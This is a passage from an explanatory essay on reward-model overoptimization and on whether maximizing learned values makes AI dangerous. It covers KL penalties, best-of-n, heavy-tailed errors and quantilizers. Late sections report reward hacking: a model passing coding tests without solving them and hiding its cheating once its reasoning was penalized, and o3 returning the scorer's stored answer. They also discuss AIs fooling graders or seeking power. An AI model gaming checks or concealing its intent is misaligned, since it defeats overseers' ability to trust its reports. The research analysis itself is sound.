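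The KL penalty did not help in these experiments. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty, so adding one had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings. KL divergence is also not a fair measure for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning reached a much larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement.

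### Results since 2024

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, and used GPT-4's judgements as the true score. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how large a divergence from the prior a given amount of preference data can justify. Their theory starts from a limit that applies even to a perfect reward. If the true value of the prior's outputs is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no distribution within K nats of the prior can raise the average by more than σ√(2K). For best-of-1,000 sampling, the limit is 3.4σ, and perfect scoring would raise the average by about 3.2σ.

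With a reward learned from M comparisons, the limit becomes

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2fM)}),

where f is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond the point where K equals the second term, further optimization has no more information about people's preferences to draw on. Ten times as many comparisons raise that point by only about 2.3 nats.

To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score for each proxy grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), both for best-of-n and for q\*, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 answers to each prompt. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

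Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can get worse as n grows. With rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, and leaving out logarithmic factors, its shortfall from a good policy is at most about

C/n + ε√n.

C is larger when the prior rarely produces good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the prior's outputs. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one is good, but it also produces more answers that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but scores above every good one. Best-of-10 returns such an answer 0.1% of the time, best-of-1,000 9.5% of the time, and best-of-60,000 almost always.

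Huang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on another measure, the chi-squared divergence. The best distribution is then

p(x) max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. An output's weight now grows in proportion to its reward above a cutoff, not exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no output becomes more than about 11 times as probable as before, whereas under a KL penalty the factor can approach 22,000. On school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method kept its gains. It still needs a suitable β, and the best value depends on the reward model's error, which developers may not know.

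The KL penalty has worked much better in image models than it did in the 2022 experiments. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards. The first was for showing the right objects, with the right numbers, colours and positions. The second was for spelling text in the picture correctly, and the third was PickScore, a model of human preferences. Before training, the model scored 0.63, 0.59 and 21.72 on these rewards, respectively. The last two columns of the table give scores from other learned judges on a separate set of prompts.

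| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | Image quality (DeQA) | Preference (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Spelling | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Spelling | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

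Training on PickScore without a penalty made different random starts produce nearly identical pictures, though it didn't reduce quality. Adding the penalty preserved the variety. Liu and colleagues conclude that a penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, because training with one reached the same high reward without the damage, though it took longer. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports a similar result for another type of image model, which scored 0.93 on the object task with or without a penalty but scored better on most other rewards with the penalty.

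This result may differ from the 2022 one because the rewards were flawed in different ways. A reward that checks for objects detects them fairly accurately but ignores how good the picture looks. The prior already makes attractive pictures, so staying near it preserves what the reward leaves out. In the language experiments, the proxy and gold models scored the same quality, and the proxy sometimes scored it wrongly. A prior that favours typical answers doesn't correct such an error if a typical-looking answer can exploit it. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an AI with no notion of boredom, a penalty for leaving the prior might therefore protect the value that the objective omits, provided the prior's outputs already reflect it.

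### Errors with heavy tails

A small KL divergence guarantees little if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the true value plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−kt) for every positive k, however small. A normal distribution has light tails. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.)

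They proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the prior, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the prior arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, its average under these policies ends up no higher than under the prior. The policies produce a few greatly overrated outputs more often and leave the probabilities of the rest almost unchanged.

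For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. Errors above t then average 1.5t. The table shows the effect of making outputs with errors above t more common. Its last column gives the largest possible rise in the average error, at the same divergence, if the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, 0.87.

| Errors above | Share under the prior | New share | Rise in average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Limit with normal errors |
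|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10^27 | 1 in a million | 1,500 | 0.00005 | 0.008 |

From each row to the next, the reward rises tenfold while the penalty shrinks. If the errors are unrelated to the true value, the true value doesn't improve. The formula for q\* also doesn't apply, because Z is infinite for every β and no best distribution exists.

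If the error has light tails and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normally distributed with variance 1, and the error is normally distributed with variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly all the highest rewards then go to mediocre outputs with large errors, and selecting ever higher rewards brings the average true value back to zero.

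Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for token sequences that would score highly with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. The best sequence was so improbable under Llama 7B-chat that using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find a worse case, but these models don't seem to have the problem in the table. Since light-tailed reward models can still suffer from overoptimization, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in practice depend on the true value.

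Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case, but it can introduce an error when the stakes really are heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading program with a capped reward has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### When the prior is itself a prediction

In practice, the prior is a network trained to predict what people write, and its predictions include mistakes, so it is not the fixed standard of acceptable behaviour assumed so far. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a penalty for leaving such a prior may permit things that the people the prior imitates would never do.

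Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. The predictor is still a good model of the person, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the predictor exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the person is infinite. Training a predictor keeps the person's divergence from the predictor small, but this doesn't limit how far a policy near the predictor can be from the person.

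Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and more to shorter ones. One such hypothesis is that people will behave as they always have until some new event, such as the first message of a new decade, and then pursue the reward by any means. No data from before the event can count against it. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 30 extra bits, the hypothesis keeps at least 2^−30 of the weight of the ordinary one. A policy that switches to that behaviour then incurs a one-time penalty of about 21 nats, however long the behaviour continues. More training data hardly helps, because it takes an extremely long time to run out of simple events that have never happened before.

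Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a real model. They simulated a conversation in which Mixtral, an open language model, wrote a student's lines and an agent wrote the teacher's. Another network scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. The agent's prior was also Mixtral, and its total divergence from that prior over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit.

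When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because after several empty replies from both sides, Mixtral also predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agent shifted toward empty replies less completely. GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the proportion of empty replies was at least as large.

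A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a pattern with a prior probability of 1 in 22,000 happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Their experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that a predictor fails to rule out. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the policies with the highest reward are generally simple, which the theorem also requires.

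One proposal is a more cautious prior that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the person. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the system would ask for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an action that the person would never take has zero probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this prior.

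### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 quantilizer limits optimization differently. It ranks the prior's outputs by score, keeps the top fraction s, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the prior. With s = 1/1,000, it picks a typical member of the best 0.1%, and its KL divergence from the prior is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

This guarantees that no output becomes more than 1/s times as probable as it was under the prior, so the expected harm is at most 1/s times the prior's, however badly the score misjudges it. If s is 0.001, a disaster that the prior would cause once in a million tries can happen at most once in 1,000. An output with an error of a billion has no advantage over any other output in the top fraction, so the trick in the table of heavy-tailed errors doesn't work.

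The guarantee limits harm but doesn't ensure any benefit. Kwa and colleagues analysed essentially the same procedure, which chooses at random among outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. They found that when the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to the prior's. The argument about learned predictors applies here too. If the people a predictor imitates would never cause a disaster, but the predictor gives one a probability of 1 in 22,000, a quantilizer with s = 1/1,000 could cause it about 4.5% of the time.

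### Whether staying typical costs quality

Leo Gao thought it was acceptable for guidance to trade quality for typicality with faces, but called the same trade "fatally flawed" for planning. Gao argued that most good futures look strange from the present, and that an AI with an imperfect model of the world would in effect have to stay close to familiar plans, so it could not do anything very new.

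Jacob Cannell replied that a planning model can learn from its own simulated futures, so that its prior grows to include new things, and that people plan for unfamiliar futures without much difficulty. Another participant suggested that the right counterpart to a face generator is a system that turns noise into plans that a judge expects to have good consequences. Since face generators don't break under this kind of pressure, the participant saw no reason why the planner should, but conceded that trying out plans carries risks that trying out faces does not.

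The image results partly support this side. With a penalty, the model placed objects just as accurately and its pictures looked better, so typicality and quality don't always conflict. But good-looking pictures were already typical of the prior, so the experiment provides little evidence about plans unlike anything in the prior.

Cannell had also suggested retraining the judge as the generator improves. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might do for language models, but did not measure it. If developers retrain the reward model k times at equal distances along the way, their curve predicts that the final gold score will rise by b d log k. The calculation assumes that every new round of labels is as reliable as the first. That is harder to achieve when labeling the consequences of plans than when labeling photographs of faces.

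Gao's worry is more serious for long plans than for single choices. Always producing an output with a prior probability of one in a billion gives a KL divergence of 20.7 nats, and a system limited to 10 nats could still produce it about half the time. But always following a 100-step plan, where each step has a probability of 1 in 100 given the steps before it, gives 460 nats. Most of the silent teacher's divergence came from the first few replies, because the rest of the pattern was easy to predict. A KL penalty increases as behavior becomes less predictable under the prior, whether the result is good or bad, so it can block an original and beneficial plan while allowing a crude, repetitive exploit.

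## From maximized images to maximized values

Nate Soares used faces to make a point about values. The full argument from one to the other has several steps, which are as follows.

1. The input with the highest score for a learned concept is usually not an instance of the concept.
2. A learned concept of a good future would fail in the same way.
3. A capable AI would search for whatever scores highest on that concept.
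4. Keeping the search close to familiar outcomes would cost too much.

If all four are true, an AI whose values look right in every ordinary case could still steer towards a future that nobody wants. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it, would give all four together a 24% chance. But AI could also go wrong in other ways, and Soares offered the remark as one of many objections to Katja Grace's article.

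### Whether the top-scoring input is an instance

The image evidence bears most directly on this step. Very different search methods find meaningless images that ordinary classifiers and CLIP score higher than most real photographs. The best objection is that this result depends on how the model was trained, since gradient ascent on adversarially trained classifiers produces recognizable animals and objects. But the searches that produced whole objects had to stay within a fixed distance of a plausible starting image, so they didn't test what a search without that limit would find.

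There is also some doubt about which test is right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), points out that a current image generator draws a reasonable cat when asked for the most cat-like image possible. Carlsmith leans towards the gradient search as the better test, because people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them either, but finds the question unclear. Asking for a drawing shows what the system produces when someone mentions the concept, while the search finds what gets the highest score. Which test matters for safety depends on whether a future AI would use such a score to choose its plans.

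### Whether a good future is like a face

Ronny Fernandez observes that people judge faces almost perfectly but plans much less well, which makes Grace's comparison between faces and values look weaker. Suppose developers trained a network to judge plans the way a GAN trains its discriminator, using examples that people had labelled. If people mistook a harmful plan for a good one, they would label it wrongly, and a network that learned the labels flawlessly would repeat the mistake. A standard example is an AI that guards a diamond. If a thief replaces the diamond and feeds false pictures to the cameras, everything looks fine to the person labelling the plans.

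Anyone can see that a fooling image doesn't show a face, so developers can label it correctly and train again, but they can't do that with a plan that fools them. This difference gives some support to the step from faces to values, though it depends on errors that developers don't recognize, which the image experiments barely test.

Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024) reconstructs the more general reason to expect trouble. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. Suppose an AI has one that is slightly wrong. It may agree closely with the right one on the limited options people normally face, but extreme optimization searches a far larger space, where the two may not agree at all. In that case, the highest possible score on the wrong function is no evidence of an outcome's real value, so we should expect that outcome to be about as good as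 a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to anyone.

Carlsmith doesn't consider this airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. Much depends on what "slightly wrong" means. Let V be the true value of an outcome and S the learned score, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If x′ has the highest score and x\* the highest value, then

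V(x′) ≥ S(x′) − ε ≥ S(x\*) − ε ≥ V(x\*) − 2ε.

Choosing by the learned score then loses at most 2ε of true value, however hard the AI searches. Small errors everywhere are therefore harmless, but a score that is right almost everywhere and enormously wrong in a few places is dangerous. Grace expected learned values to contain many small errors, which sounds like the harmless kind. Fooling images and the fooled cameras are examples of the dangerous kind, and good performance on ordinary cases doesn't show which kind of error a score has.

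The best objection to Carlsmith's reconstruction, which Carlsmith also raises, is that it seems to apply to people as well as machines. If the argument is right, even a tiny difference in values could make the result worthless. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future that repeats one perfect experience forever, which is Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a worthless future. Someone who wants to maximize happiness and someone who only wants to minimize suffering agree about most everyday choices, but given unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. By the same reasoning, people shouldn't trust even their future selves, whose values may shift a little after reading a book.

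Fernandez suggested measuring such differences by finding the best possible universe according to each person's values, then asking how much worse the other person's universe is by their own standards. Ege Erdil expected the gap to be very large even between himself and Fernandez, who agreed. Carlsmith is more hopeful, and thinks a great many people would do much better than an AI that turned everything into paperclips.

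Defenders can reply that an AI differs from any person far more than people differ from one another. This is probably true of how the AI works inside, but defenders who say so accept that some amount of similarity is enough, and nobody knows how much. No person has ever had the power to rearrange the universe, so we can't settle the question from human history. The step from images to values is plausible for values that someone optimizes without limit, but the claim that any error at all would be fatal is much harder to defend.

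### Why anyone would build the maximizer

In the online discussion of Grace's article, Ben West asked why an AI would maximize a concept at all. He understood Grace to be saying that if a system learns to plan for a paperclip factory much as a GAN learns to make faces, its errors should be like a face generator's, which are not monstrous. Someone could misuse the discriminator to make monsters, but that seemed irrelevant if nobody does so in practice.

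One answer is that a common form of reinforcement learning has this structure. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how well they will turn out. DaemonicSigil, the commenter who had taken Soares to mean the discriminator, compared the actor to a GAN's generator and the critic to its discriminator. Developers want the actor to keep behaving well after they stop supplying labels. But without labels the critic stops learning, and the actor can then find actions that the critic wrongly rates highly.

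Reinforcement learning does produce systems that exploit their graders. Stable Diffusion trained without a KL penalty, for example, learned to show the right objects while picture quality fell. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a language model training on programming tasks had learned to pass the tests without solving the problems. When they penalized reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3, when asked to speed up a program, instead found the scoring code's copy of the correct answer and returned it. When asked afterwards, the model acknowledged that this was not what the user wanted.

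The practical answer to West's question is therefore that developers build systems that maximize scores because this makes them more capable. The evidence is weaker on what goals the resulting models have. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, so a model can learn to cheat without having high scores as a goal. The o3 case is stronger evidence of such a goal than an exploit learned by trial and error, because o3 worked out the trick during a test. METR caught o3 cheating on several tasks, but across most of its test suite this happened in only a small share of runs, which is weak evidence of a general drive for high scores. Carlsmith, writing in late 2025, found that misbehaving models mostly pursued recognizable goals, such as finishing the task, and had seen no especially worrying case of a model turning on people to pursue an alien long-term goal.

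### Turner's distinction between grades and values

The most fundamental objection to this step, made by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, is that agents don't normally try to maximize the activation of their own concepts. People who want a good relationship, for example, don't search for the one that would most strongly excite the "good relationship" circuits in their brains. They might well find a plan that did so attractive if it came to mind, but they wouldn't want to find one whose only merit was to fool their judgement.

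Turner contrasts two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. She somehow gets one child to care only about doing what she would *rate* as working hard, while the other cares about working hard itself.

At first they behave alike. Then the first child notices that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym, so he spends more time there. As he gets smarter, he studies his model of her judgement as if it were a computer program. Eventually he discovers that drawing certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees would make it return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, so he no longer has a reason to do schoolwork.

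The second child also predicts and compares the results of his plans. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he predicts that it will distract him during maths, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He never looks for the plan he would rate most highly. A plan that involves symbols on a blackboard doesn't appeal to him if it involves no work.

Turner calls the first child's way of thinking grader optimization. It can occur even if the grader exists only as a calculation inside the AI. Ordinary planning uses a grader without optimizing for its output, as when someone thinks of five things to do with a brother today and picks the one that sounds most fun.

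The number of options matters because the highest of several estimates tends to be an overestimate, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the errors in judging them follow a normal distribution. The top-rated of five plans is overrated by 1.2 standard deviations on average, the top-rated of 1,000 by 3.2, and the top-rated of a million by 4.9. With errors like these, even an enormous search does limited damage. The blackboard trick produces a different kind of error, over a million times larger than an ordinary rating. A child who considers five sensible plans will almost certainly not think of the trick, but a child who searches all possible plans will choose it every time.

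Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an AI as capable as the one it grades. More or smarter graders don't solve the problem, because the AI still has a reason to fool them. OpenAI's experience with penalizing suspicious reasoning fits this prediction. Turner concluded that developers should give up on building AIs that aim for high evaluations and try to build ones more like the second child.

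If Turner is right, fooling images are weak evidence about an AI of this second kind. They show what happens when a search for high scores runs over every possible input, and the second child never runs that search. Turner did not claim that such a child could never be deceived. The child wouldn't try to trick himself, but someone who controlled what he saw could still trick him.

### Strong selection by another route

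Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that regardless of how a useful AI thinks, it must select strongly among plans, because most possible plans achieve nothing. Developers want it to select for good results. If it selects for something slightly different, strong selection can still lead to a bad outcome.

Shah imagined a third child, who values taking on challenges that require hard work. He enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He never tries to fool a grader, but he still doesn't turn out as his mother wanted. An AI could acquire such a value by accident. If developers want diamonds but mistakenly reward a plan that produced only pictures of diamonds, they may strengthen the AI's desire for pictures. If they reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, the AI may eventually cover everything in quartz.

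Shah thought that considering only two or three plans doesn't remove the problem, because something has to select those few from all the possible ones. Shah also thought Turner was too pessimistic about graders, since a grader doesn't have to be free of errors if the AI it grades can't exploit them.

Turner answered that the two approaches are not equally risky. An AI that perfectly pursues a grader's ratings will not make diamonds, even if the grader cares about diamonds, whereas an AI that cares about diamonds itself will make them. Values also don't need to be perfect, because the AI uses them to guide its search and doesn't search for ways to exploit them. If one of many diamond-related habits were missing, the AI might only make fewer diamonds. Shah accepted that values can be imperfect but worried about wrong values, such as a desire for pictures, which would guide the search just as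 effectively.

Turner and Shah are both largely right, because they are discussing different errors. Turner gives a good reason to doubt that an AI must seek out its own fooling images, while Shah gives a good reason to think that a wrong concept remains dangerous even if the AI never seeks them out. The covering of quartz, however, resembles an ordinary classification mistake repeated on a vast scale, not a maximized image. Strange images are therefore poor evidence for Shah's concern, which needs support from studies of what trained systems value and how those values carry over to new situations.

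### Using a concept as a filter

Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous if an AI optimized for them extremely hard, but doesn't think developers need to build such an AI. They could instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses actions such as resisting shutdown. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, which requires a less accurate concept of a cat than making the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, an honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

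Suppose one AI avoids violating honesty, while another avoids violating a slightly different virtue that Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". The two concepts agree throughout training but differ in some strange cases. The second AI is still safe if they also agree in the cases where it could do serious harm. Even where they disagree, it may behave oddly without causing a catastrophe. By contrast, almost any ambitious long-term goal gives an AI a reason to seek power.

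This is a good objection to the idea that every learned concept must survive maximization, but the AI may have another goal that favors plans the filter wrongly passes. If an AI is trying to make as much money as possible, and the most profitable plans are dishonest, it benefits from finding one that its concept of honesty fails to catch. Suppose the filter misses one dishonest plan in a million, independently each time. An AI that considers 100 such plans has a 0.01% chance of finding one that gets through, but one that considers ten million almost certainly will. The search therefore selects for the filter's mistakes, much as an attack on an image classifier does, even though it doesn't maximize honesty.

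Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor" and regards it as one of the main difficulties. It is worst when an AI has many easy ways to seize power, because blocking some leaves many others. Carlsmith therefore also wants to limit what AIs can do, and to rely first on systems of intermediate ability that could help with safety research. To Carlsmith, trusting a superhuman AI with alien motives to keep refusing power still seems extremely dangerous.

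### Whether familiar outcomes are safe enough, and good enough

The last step claims that staying near familiar outcomes sacrifices too much. Leo Gao argued that doing so would rule out most good futures, because they would look strange to us today. Formal results also show that a KL penalty can block an original plan while permitting a crude exploit. Jacob Cannell disagreed, and described a planner modelled on guided image generation. One network would learn from human behaviour and the AI's own simulations to generate realistic sequences of events. Another would recognize which sequences led to good results and steer the first network towards them.

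Cannell argued that too much guidance in such a planner produces an unrealistic plan, the counterpart of a grotesque face, and that such a plan wouldn't work. The dangerous error is more like asking an image model for a happy child and getting a highly realistic picture of a corpse. The generator works well in that case, and the error comes from a recognizer too weak to tell good outcomes from bad ones, or from badly chosen settings.

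The example is a useful correction to Soares's remark because it separates realism from value. But it also shows that staying near the prior has a limit. A prior that measures only realism doesn't penalize a realistic corpse, so it doesn't protect against the error Cannell considers most dangerous. Unrealistic plans can also do harm. An attempt to reorganize a hospital or a power grid could kill people even if the plan had no chance of working.

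Cannell was optimistic about the recognizer because networks could recognize images better than people long before they could generate convincing ones, which suggests that judging plans may be easier than making them. Besides retraining the recognizer, developers could test it and the planner in a simulation before using them. However, Turner's objection applies here. Judging is usually easier than generating, but not when the generator searches for the judge's errors. Fernandez's point also applies, since better training helps only as far as somebody can label the plans correctly.

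Erdil's reply was about the harm rare mistakes can do. A low average error rate doesn't limit the damage from a single error. If a face generator produces a monster once in a million tries, nobody is hurt, and developers can use the failure to improve it. When an AI makes important decisions, there may be no second attempt. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an AI that makes a million of them has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

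Erdil also doubted that imitating people would keep an AI safe. An AI that only did what people would do could work faster and more cheaply, but it would share their mistakes and never produce a better plan than theirs. People might also plausibly do dangerous things, such as building a powerful AI that maximizes something. If the planner were trained on its own simulations, as Cannell proposed, it would no longer be limited to human ideas, but its prior would no longer represent behaviour that people have tried and found acceptable.

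Another commenter objected that diffusion is not the strongest way to plan. The commenter said that tree search, which explores branching sequences of possible moves, is much better at finding rare, highly valuable plans but tends to exploit errors in the model it uses to predict results. Cannell thought tree search was too hard to scale up to matter for general AI.

Keeping an AI close to familiar plans limits its usefulness more for some tasks than for others. Shah thought that restricting an AI to plans much like those people had already tried would make it meaningfully safer in the medium term, but expected people to want very new plans eventually. The restriction may matter little for checking software or running routine experiments. But to cure a disease that no existing approach can cure, the AI would have to try something new, and its developers would have the least experience to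 help them judge the result.
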